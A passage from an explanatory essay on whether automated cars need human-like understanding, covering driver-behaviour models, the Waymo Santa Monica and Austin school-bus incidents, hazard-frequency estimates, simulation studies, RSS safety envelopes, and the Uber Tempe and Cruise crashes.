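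In the second emergency, an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. People drove three versions of this in a simulator at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 people in each. In the steep version, the other car cut sharply across the lane, and most people escaped by steering towards the lane it had left. In the shallow version, it came only partway in, and they typically passed it on the shoulder side. In the middle version, it headed straight for them, and most of them crashed. The model followed the same pattern and crashed in 82.3% of its runs of the middle version. Its typical reaction times were close to the human ones, which ranged from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds, although in the shallow version it usually steered at least half a second too late.

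The researchers set 13 of the model's parameters by hand to match people in these two emergencies. They then tested the unchanged model on a simulator study from Guelph in Canada, in which a car turns right at a red light into the path of a driver who has right of way. Both the model and the 26 human drivers avoided most collisions when the car first waited at the stop line, but often crashed when it came through without stopping. Their median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of each other.

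The Guelph result is the best evidence for the model because nobody had tuned it to those data. But the test involved only one other vehicle, which did not respond to the driver. For each scenario, the researchers also programmed in the relevant norm, such as yielding or keeping in lane. A person has to know which norms apply without being told, and this is the part of the task closest to understanding.

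The simulator studies are also evidence of people's limits. All the participants presumably knew what lanes and red lights are for, yet most crashed in the middle version of the swerve. In Guelph, about one in ten drivers showed no noticeable reaction before hitting the car that failed to stop, possibly because they were distracted. Each participant there faced three conflicts, but after the first they had begun to expect trouble, and reaction times and collision rates changed so much that Schumann and colleagues discarded the rest. Practice with a kind of event therefore affected how people handled it, as it does for a trained network.

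This is only weak evidence against the claim that understanding matters, because the emergencies allowed a few seconds at most and tested quick reactions more than interpretation. None of these experiments resembles the problem faced by the motorists who turned round in front of the tsunami.

### A good model of a person is not the best driver

To find out which parts of the model mattered, Schumann and colleagues removed them one at a time. Several of the simplified versions drove better than the original in some emergencies. Without the gradual build-up of evidence, the model avoided every crash with the car that failed to stop. Without the expectation that others will follow the rules, it avoided nearly all of them. Letting the full model consider ten times as many plans cut its crash rate in the middle version of the swerve from 82.3% to 51.6%.

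These changes made the model less like a person, and not all of them would make a safe car. The version that reacted at once usually crashed in the shallow swerve, because it braked to a halt in the other car's path and could no longer steer away. A version that treated its prediction of the other car as certain avoided every collision in the swerve and junction tests, but the researchers warn that swerving that early could cause a crash if the oncoming car returned to its own lane. Expecting others to obey the rules is also useful in ordinary traffic, where a driver who prepared for every physically possible movement would hardly get anywhere.

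A benchmark needs to include human delays, such as the time it takes to move a foot between pedals, but there would be no reason to build these into a car. Schumann and colleagues say they aimed to represent human drivers, not to design a vehicle controller. A car can pass a test against the Reference Driver even if its software doesn't compute anything resembling surprise.

A car might also run a model of human behaviour to predict what the people around it will do, which IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* mentions among the Delft researchers' aims. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes that an automated car could compute surprise on board to measure how predictable other road users are. Neither use requires the car to choose its own actions as a person does.

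The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who created active inference, went further in a comment that Waymo published, saying that the theory was built to give machines "situational awareness". The experiments offer only limited support for the theory. One distinctive feature is that an agent also values actions that will reduce its uncertainty. Removing this feature made almost no difference in the three emergencies, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that what remained would resemble an established engineering method for planning under uncertainty. They expect the feature to matter more where something blocks the driver's view.

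Waymo helped develop the yardstick it uses to assess its own cars, so it has an interest in what standard the yardstick sets. The model is most sensitive to the constant *λ*, and moderate changes to *λ* can make its reaction times wrong by seconds. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check choices such as the value of *λ*.

### The collision in Santa Monica

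On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US accident investigator NTSB, gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

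According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. The company said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post doesn't name the model, but it was probably NIEON, because *Nature Communications* did not accept the Reference Driver paper until May.

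The difference in speed matters, since an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But if the car and the modelled human both approached at 17 mph and braked equally hard, at around 8 metres per second squared, the human would have started braking only about a quarter of a second later. The post gives no reaction time, braking force or margin of error for the human, so readers cannot check whether the model is accurate enough to support a difference of that size. Using the newer model would not settle the question either, because Schumann and colleagues list pedestrians who step into the road from the side, and road users hidden behind obstacles, among the things it doesn't yet represent properly.

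The trade publication electrive's *It did brake* (2026) criticised the tone of Waymo's statement because it expressed no regret towards the child or her family. An investigation by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, bears more directly on the comparison. NHTSA opened it to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time (NHTSA, 2026, quoted in the AI Incident Database). The regulator noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

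Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appears, and by then the approach speed is fixed. A careful person might have been driving more slowly because of the school, the queue and the time of day. In Gibson and Crooks's terms, the gaps between the queuing cars made the field of safe travel shorter than it looked. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, and 17² minus 6² is almost 16². A car that braked just as hard from the same point would have stopped short of the girl if it had been travelling at a little under 16 mph. This estimate is rough, because she was moving too and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she stepped out. It also doesn't show how fast careful people drive along that street, which investigators could measure on other school mornings.

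Understanding might have helped by lowering the approach speed. Someone who knows what happens outside a school at 8:30 expects children to appear from between cars. But a car could slow down just as much by following a rule based on a map of schools and the time of day.

Other school cases fall outside the comparison. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that were loading or unloading, or failed to stop fully for them. Such a car may have no collision to avoid, so a model of how people avoid collisions cannot show that it drove wrongly. The relevant standard is what a careful driver does on seeing a stopped school bus.

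### The careful and competent driver in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes this kind of comparison a legal standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. Only the crash rates of whole fleets can show whether that happens. Like the UN rules adopted in June 2026, the Act sets a standard for how vehicles drive, so a vehicle can meet it without causal or human-like understanding.

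Setting the standard does involve understanding. British law on careless driving already judges people against a competent and careful driver, given the circumstances such a driver could be expected to know about. To decide how fast that driver would pass a school, an assessor has to consider what the driver would notice and infer from it. The vehicle only has to drive at the resulting speed, without doing this reasoning itself.

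The standard can be easy to meet in a sudden emergency. Most of the attentive people in Leeds hit the oncoming car when it took the middle course, so an automated car that did the same might still meet the standard. In other situations, the standard may require a machine to do things it doesn't need to do for its own safety. *Self-Driving Cars and Humans Face Inevitable Collisions*, an essay republished in Scientific American, gives the example of a stop sign. A person stops partly to have time to look around, while an automated car can scan the whole junction in a fraction of a second. But if the car rolled through, it would alarm people nearby, because they expect drivers to stop.

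The "careful and competent" standard is hardest to apply in the strange situations at the centre of the dispute. When another car brakes or swerves, researchers can simulate a human driver's response and measure the reaction time and impact speed. They have no such model for how a driver responds when roadworks block the only legal way out of a street, or when a delivery driver waves the car onto the pavement. Assessors could present such scenes to experienced drivers and record what they would do, but the drivers might well disagree, and the law would then have to accept a range of answers.

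## Covering rare cases with data and simulation

One way to do without human-like understanding is to anticipate more situations. A company drives its cars many miles, finds the situations they handle badly, trains them on those situations and repeats the process. It can also generate rare scenes in a simulator instead of waiting to meet them on the road. If this worked well enough, examples alone could make a car respond reliably, which is understanding in the weakest sense.

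### How many miles it takes to use up the surprises

Koopman recalls that the theory in the industry's early days was that enough data would eventually capture every edge case. He thinks companies have since spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many. He compares training data to the results of a million lottery tickets, which would show the small prizes well but almost certainly not include a Powerball grand prize, at odds of 1 in 292 million. Severe crashes, which matter most, are also very rare per mile.

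The number of different hazards matters as well as their total frequency. For example, cars in one hypothetical city might face ten hazards that each occur once per million miles, while cars in another face 10,000 hazards that each occur once per billion miles. Both cities would produce one event per 100,000 miles, so a company could not tell them apart by incident rate alone.

Suppose engineers permanently fix each hazard the first time a car meets it. If there are *N* hazards and each occurs at a rate of *r* per mile, the number left after *m* miles is on average

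*N e^(−rm)*.

After 100 million miles in the first city, the cars have met each hazard about 100 times, so the engineers have almost certainly fixed all ten. In the second city, the cars have met each hazard only 0.1 times on average. The engineers have fixed about 950 hazards there, but about 90% (*e*^(−0.1)) remain, and the cars still meet one about every 110,000 miles.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In the second city, 76% of the hazards would remain after that distance. According to NHTSA, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so it drove about 170 million in the following year. At that pace, halving the hazards in the second city would take about four years, starting from zero miles. A larger fleet would halve them sooner, but it would also meet more hazards per day until then.

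The calculation assumes that each fix covers only one hazard. If the 10,000 hazards instead belonged to 1,000 families of ten, and a lesson about one member covered the other nine, 37% of the families would remain uncovered after 100 million miles. With families of 100, almost none would. Data collection therefore fails to cover the long tail only if lessons carry over poorly to related cases. Causal understanding should make the families larger, since a system that represents who controls a stop sign does not need a separate lesson for each kind of jacket. A network might also generalise this widely without causal understanding, which experiments could test.

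New hazards also keep appearing. Even if engineers perfectly fixed each hazard after a car first met it, cars would in the long run meet unfixed hazards as often as new ones appeared. Koopman accepts that a company doesn't need to catch every hazard, only enough for people to tolerate the remaining risk. He thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. A company can also keep its cars away from a hazard, as Waymo did in 2026 while it worked on remedies for recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway construction zones.

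### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A real company does not know how many hazards it faces or how rare each one is. It can still estimate how often it will meet something new, using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. If a log contains *n* events, and *n₁* of them are the only example of their kind, the Good-Turing estimate is

*P(the next event is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / n*.

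This is because any event in the log, had it happened last, would have been new only if no other event in the log was of the same kind. That is true of a fraction *n₁/n* of the events. If the events arrived in random order, the next one should have about the same chance of being new.

In the two invented cities, each log would contain about 1,000 events after 100 million miles if engineers kept recording situations after fixing them. In the first city, each kind would appear about 100 times and none would appear only once, so the estimate is zero. In the second, about 905 kinds would appear exactly once, so the estimate is about 90%. Engineers could therefore tell the cities apart from their logs, even though the incident rates are the same.

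The method assumes that events are independent and come from an unchanging mix. A snowstorm violates the first assumption by producing many related events at once, and moving to a new city violates the second. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort events into kinds. If a car misreads a scene with high confidence and nothing bad happens, the event may never enter the log. The estimate gives a blocked driveway the same weight as a child in the road.

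### What improves with more data

Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall as its training data, size or computing budget grows. Errors often follow a power law, so each doubling of the data cuts them by the same proportion. If each doubling removed 10% of the errors, halving them would take about 96 times as much data, which can make even steady progress very expensive.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Naumann and colleagues studied how end-to-end driving models scale with larger networks and more cameras. Baniodeh and colleagues found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results, and worked out which model sizes make the best use of a given amount of computation. These findings concern overall performance, which can improve with little progress on rare events because ordinary driving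 dominates the average.

Jeon and colleagues ran a scaling experiment and examined the models' internals. They used nine-second recordings from Waymo and left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator could not handle. A model that imitated the recorded drivers improved along a curved power law and levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation on no more than 10,000 scenes, covered 99% of the distance to its goals and had far fewer collisions than the first.

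The researchers tested what the models had learned about other vehicles by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict those vehicles' future positions from a model's internal signals. More data made the imitation model's signals more informative, but much more so for vehicles going straight than for those turning or reversing. More data also helped the models ignore distant vehicles, but they did not fully learn which nearby ones were dangerous, and in near-collisions they often registered the dangerous vehicle too late.

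Performance on the uncommon cases therefore did not improve as much as average performance. However, the models were small by industrial standards and received the positions of other vehicles directly instead of camera images. The plateau at 50 hours may reflect the size or design of the imitation model more than a limit on what models can learn from data.

Another experiment gives some support to the case for causal understanding. When the researchers corrected a model's internal prediction of another vehicle's path, the model's own plan often became safer. But when they removed surrounding vehicles at random, the models drove worse, even though this should have made driving easier. The models apparently used other vehicles partly for information about danger and partly as cues that had merely coincided with the right action in training.

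Jeon and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding randomly chosen ones. Companies therefore do not have to collect more of everything, but getting enough rare scenarios is difficult.

### Generating rare scenes

Older simulators use three-dimensional models of streets and vehicles that programmers build by hand. A newer method uses a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. It generates what the sensors would record a moment later, based on what they have recorded so far and what the car does next. Repeating this step produces a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions affect what its sensors record. Engineers can start from a real recording and change the weather or add something that wasn't there.

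Waymo calls its system of this kind the Waymo World Model. In its account of lessons from its own driving, Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles and says closed-loop simulation lets engineers find and test some very rare events before the cars encounter them in traffic. The account does not include a success rate, such as how many simulated failures later occurred on real roads.

*OpenLongTail*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), evaluates a more modest use of generation, which is adding missing camera views to real dashcam videos. Dashcams film many strange events, but they only face forward, and driving models usually need several camera views. The system first estimates the path of the car that filmed the video, then estimates how far away each part of the image is and works out where that part would appear to a side camera. For rear cameras it uses earlier frames, because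 the road ahead of the car later becomes the road behind it. A video generator fills in whatever no frame shows.

The researchers used the results to train Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model from the chip company NVIDIA. The model received the real front view, an enlarged part of that view, and two side views that could be real or generated. The researchers tested it in a closed-loop simulator on rare events such as roadworks, unusual vehicles and complicated junctions.

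| Additional training | Driving score (higher is better) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 ordinary clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary clips and rare clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Ordinary clips and rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| As in the row above, plus Waymo clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated views were nearly as useful as real ones, which could help anyone with a large collection of dashcam footage. But about 85% of the rise that Liu and colleagues emphasise, from 0.534 to 0.748, came from the ordinary clips. The model may mainly have needed to adapt to the cameras and the kind of driving in the test.

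The collision rates are also based on very few cases. The paper describes 53 events with two runs each, but percentages such as 11.1% and 5.6% match counts out of 18 and cannot come from 53 events or 106 runs. The fall from 11.1% to zero probably represents two collisions, both at complicated junctions.

Adding the Waymo clips brought back what was probably one collision, also at a complicated junction. Liu and colleagues attribute the poorer results there to a mismatch in the data. NVIDIA's rare clips included 62 scenes in which a worker or police officer directed traffic, while the Waymo clips included none. NVIDIA's also had 671 scenes in which cones or closures overrode the lane markings, compared with 52 in Waymo's. One collision is very weak evidence, but if this explanation is right, lessons from ordinary junctions carried over poorly to junctions where a person was in charge, and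 the families of hazards were small.

### Whether a simulator can surprise its makers

OpenLongTail generates new views of filmed events, so it cannot produce an event that nobody has recorded, but other simulators can. A program that combines weather, vehicles and pedestrians at random will produce scenes that nobody specified, and simulated drivers who react to one another can get into situations that nobody designed. A world model trained on a wide range of video may also be able to generate a flood or a parade that its engineers never thought to request.

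Training on such a scene is useful only if the simulator also gets the consequences right. Koopman describes driving towards a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see, and driving between them would have dragged the dog along. A simulator could easily generate a person and a dog in those positions. But if it left out the leash, a car could drive through the gap without harm, and training would reward the mistake.

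Developers also need a way to detect bad driving. Waymo uses an automated "Critic" to search road and simulated miles for unsafe or illegal behaviour. Such a program can detect a collision even in a scene its developers never imagined, because collisions look much the same everywhere. Errors about what something means are harder to detect. If the program treated a worker's hand-held stop sign like a fixed one, it would not flag a car that stopped briefly and then drove on while the sign was still up, and more simulated miles would not expose the error.

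Simulation is better at finding physical dangers nobody foresaw than at finding situations whose meaning nobody foresaw. Koopman expects generated data to help with some new combinations of familiar things, but he thinks it probably won't be enough.

### The school buses in Austin

Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses every week, according to a company statement in Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Because these encounters are common, the cars' failures in Austin, Texas, are a test of whether engineers can fix a hazard once they have found it. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and to stay stopped while children get on or off.

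Waymo explained the original fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. A car stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The first known case occurred on 22 September.

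Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". The formal recall followed in December. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

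The Austin school district disagreed, and it had video from its bus cameras. On 20 November it wrote to Waymo about 19 violations, a figure that the regulator's Tanya Topka repeats in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that five had occurred in November, after software updates. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, and Waymo refused.

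By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Of these, 14 came before the November updates and ten in the roughly ten weeks afterwards, which included school holidays. These figures show no clear improvement, though the numbers are small and some of the cars in the November cases may not yet have had the new software.

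The best-documented failure happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane street. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus. All of these people could be expected to know what a school bus is for, so human-like understanding was not enough to make them stop.

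The district also tried to help Waymo improve the software. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it and the district had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The company also reported "material improvement" after its software changes. Koopman, citing a Wired report from March 2026, describes the episode as an example of training that failed to fix a problem.

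Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

### Why the fix may have failed

The simplest explanation is that several faults caused the same illegal behaviour and the update fixed only one. The update dealt with cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off to get out of the way. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some cars that did not stop at all. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, fewer than the 19 incidents Austin had documented by then, although some incidents may not have led to citations. Investigators could test this explanation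 by checking whether the cars that passed buses after the update still calculated that they were in the way.

One remaining fault may have been in recognising the bus's signals. The question the car asked on 12 January and the decision to collect data on light patterns both fit this. More examples should help, but only if they cover the conditions in which the cars go wrong. Footage of many light patterns might do little to help a car recognise the signals of a bus seen across several lanes of traffic, just as the extra junction clips did not help Alpamayo where they lacked people directing traffic.

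Koopman speculates about a more general cause. He suggests that end-to-end training makes sophisticated behaviour easier to produce, but that when a model learns unwanted behaviour, engineers may struggle to find the examples that will remove it. This does not fit the original fault well, because Waymo's engineers traced that fault to a conflict between two aims, and the remedy was to stop the car from prioritising the wrong one. Koopman's explanation could still apply to a later fault in a learned part of the system.

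Human error was at least part of the cause of the 12 January incident. More training data for the car would not have corrected the assistant's answer, but it might have made the question unnecessary. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the causes may differ between incidents.

Waymo may have eventually solved the problem. If its cars really stopped passing school buses in March, the fix took about six months from the first known case. However, a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a measured rate of violations per encounter, and the period since March included the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

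The heavy-tail calculation assumed that engineers fix a hazard permanently after one encounter. In Austin, violations continued for months after the first fix, even though the hazard was common, the law was clear and cameras recorded the failures. Engineers at least learned quickly that the problem remained. If a hazard occurs once per billion miles and a fleet drives 170 million miles a year, engineers would wait about six years on average for the next case to test their fix.

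## Rules and physical checks that do not need to know what a thing is

A car can avoid many hazards it never met in training by keeping clear of anything solid. For example, it can stop short of a fallen wardrobe or a cow lying in the lane without knowing which it is. Engineers who rely on this idea set physical limits that a planned path may not break, such as a minimum following distance. A set of these limits is called a safety envelope.

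In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a well-known safety envelope called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They doubted that miles driven could ever prove a car safe. They thought society would tolerate at most one death per billion hours of automated driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. Checking this from crash records would take about 30 billion miles, or roughly 175 years at the pace of Waymo's fleet in the year to June 2026. A company would also have to start the count again whenever it changed its planning software.

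### How far behind to follow

RSS requires a following distance long enough for the car behind to stop without hitting the car ahead, even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it plausibly can.

The car behind travels a distance of *vρ* before it brakes, where *v* is its speed and *ρ* is its response time. At 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, that distance is 10 metres.

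It may also have been speeding up when the other car braked. Accelerating at *a* during the response time *ρ* adds *½aρ²*, which is 0.375 metres if *a* is 3 metres per second squared.

Its speed is now *v + aρ*, or 21.5 metres per second. Braking at a rate *b*, the car needs a distance of *(v + aρ)²/2b* to stop. At 4 metres per second squared, this is 57.8 metres, by far the largest term.

The car ahead also needs room to stop, and the car behind can use that room. From speed *u*, with braking *B*, the car ahead travels *u²/2B*. At 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore

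*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B*

which comes to 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum is zero.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car behind could also brake at 8 metres per second squared, 14 metres would be enough. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the gap would have to be 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that treating every car ahead as if it stood still would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the assumed values.

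When the gap becomes too short, the car must start braking within its response time. It must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is still too short. These rules prevent it from hitting the car ahead, because the gap always becomes too short before a collision, and responding as required from that moment prevents it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this for motion along a lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The guarantee holds only if the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than *B*, and the car behind has measured the distance and speeds correctly.

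The formula has no term for what the object is, so the car needs 68 metres for anything stationary (*u* = 0), whether it is a wardrobe or a cow. Other parts of RSS do depend on what things mean. One rule is that right of way is "given, not taken". Under another, a car driving against the direction of its lane is expected to brake harder than the car it is facing. RSS as a whole is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally social", since it depends on what a society accepts. People supply this understanding when they write the rules and choose the numbers, as they do with the "careful and competent" standard.

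### Guarding a learned driver with something simpler

An envelope can also check a planner that nobody fully understands. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for guarding learned components with simpler ones. Engineers cannot establish how a large network will behave in every situation, but they can examine a short program that calculates stopping distances. If the network proposes a path that breaks a limit, the guard rejects it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe the aim as using AI safely rather than trying to make "safe AI".

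Bloomfield and Rushby concede in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a guard usually needs learned perception too. The distance formula is simple arithmetic, but something has to find the other vehicle and measure its distance. In a car, a trained network normally does this, and in their view its accuracy "cannot be assured". If the network misses a lorry, the planner may choose a path towards it and the guard will approve that path.

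Separate sensors help to the extent that they fail at different times. If two systems each independently missed one object in 1,000, both would miss the same object once in a million. If darkness or spray made both miss the same objects, the combined rate would still be one in 1,000. Lidar avoids part of the problem because it measures surfaces without first identifying them, but software still has to separate solid objects from spray and determine which objects are in the vehicle's path.

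Waymo's separate checking layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is probably not simple enough for engineers to examine line by line. Waymo's description includes no figures for how often the layer rejects a trajectory or how often it is wrong.

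Learning is useful here because a program can check a stopping distance without identifying anything, but it cannot check traffic law that way. A path past a stopped school bus may leave plenty of room on every side and still be illegal. Waymo had already described its layer when one of its cars passed the stopped bus in Austin in January 2026. The layer may have relied on the same wrong answer from the remote assistant as the planner did.

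Physical checks also give little protection when the danger is not a solid obstacle. Software that only detects obstacles can treat floodwater or wet concrete as flat, empty road.

### Tempe, 2018: a path that changed with the label

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. The investigators also reconstructed what the software did.

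The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. From then on, the software kept changing its label for her, and her predicted path changed with it.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
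| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Uber's software used an object's label and earlier positions to predict where it would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay put. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman walking across the road as something that had just appeared.

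Uber's system never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

A better rule would have kept the record of her positions however the system labelled her. Projecting her path from them would have shown her entering the car's lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at 20 metres per second, the speed in the worked example. With the values used there, the car needed 68 metres to stop for a stationary object, so even moderate braking would have been enough.

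Uber made this change after the crash. In its own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. But it also labelled her correctly and treated crossing the road as one of her possible goals, so the simulation does not show how much the position record contributed.

The woman's movement gave enough warning in this crash, so very little depended on knowing what she was doing. A human driver would have seen that someone pushing a bicycle is on foot and likely to keep walking. That knowledge would have mattered more if she had been standing still at the kerb, with no movement from which to predict her path. The label "bicycle" made the prediction worse because it implied that someone was riding along the lane.

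The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled in automated mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's system also classified pedestrians, so the result supports adding a second, simpler system more than it supports braking without classifying objects.

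### San Francisco, 2023: a safe stop that wasn't

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from both firms' reports.

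The woman had walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two would collide. After the other car hit her, the robotaxi no longer tracked her reliably.

The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The car sent a braking command about half a second later, after detecting that something occupied the road ahead. It had no reliable label for her, but assumed the object might be a person. The check worked without identifying the object, but too late to prevent the impact.

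The car stopped, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) explains that this led the car to pull over. Exponent, in a passage that the car website The Autopian quotes, traced the error to the lidar's view just before impact, which included only the woman's raised leg. The car did not need to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that it was already in the lane next to the kerb but had misjudged its location.

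Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a safe state, usually a stop, for a vehicle that cannot continue. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term only means a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. The car finally stopped because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

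The RSS distance rule would have forbidden the second movement if the car had located the woman under it. For a stopped car with something stationary in front of it, the values in the worked example give a minimum gap of about 0.66 metres, and a person under the car is closer than that. A stricter distance rule would not have helped, because the car lacked information about her position.

Three other rules could have helped:

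- Slow down for anyone on a crossing. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way. Koopman thinks this may have broken California law.
- Brake as soon as anything solid enters the lane.
- After any collision, stay still until a person has checked the scene. This would have prevented the dragging even if the car had registered only that it had hit something.

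The third rule leaves a person to work out what happened. To do this alone, the robotaxi would have had to infer that the pedestrian was probably underneath it, because another car had just hit her close by, she had vanished from tracking, and something had then struck the robotaxi's front. The evidence was available, since a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

Making this connection requires an understanding of cause and effect, because the reason to stay still is that someone may be under the car, but it does not require a human-like understanding of why she was crossing or what a robotaxi is for. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a method that might help, predictive processing, in which a system predicts what its sensors should detect and corrects its model when they detect something else. Such a system could have inferred that a person who was there a moment ago should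 still be nearby.

Some Cruise staff thought it was unreasonable to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and the law firm's report includes the phrase "insane hypothetical". But Exponent accepted that some human drivers would have braked or swerved. It also concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

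### Adding a rule after each failure

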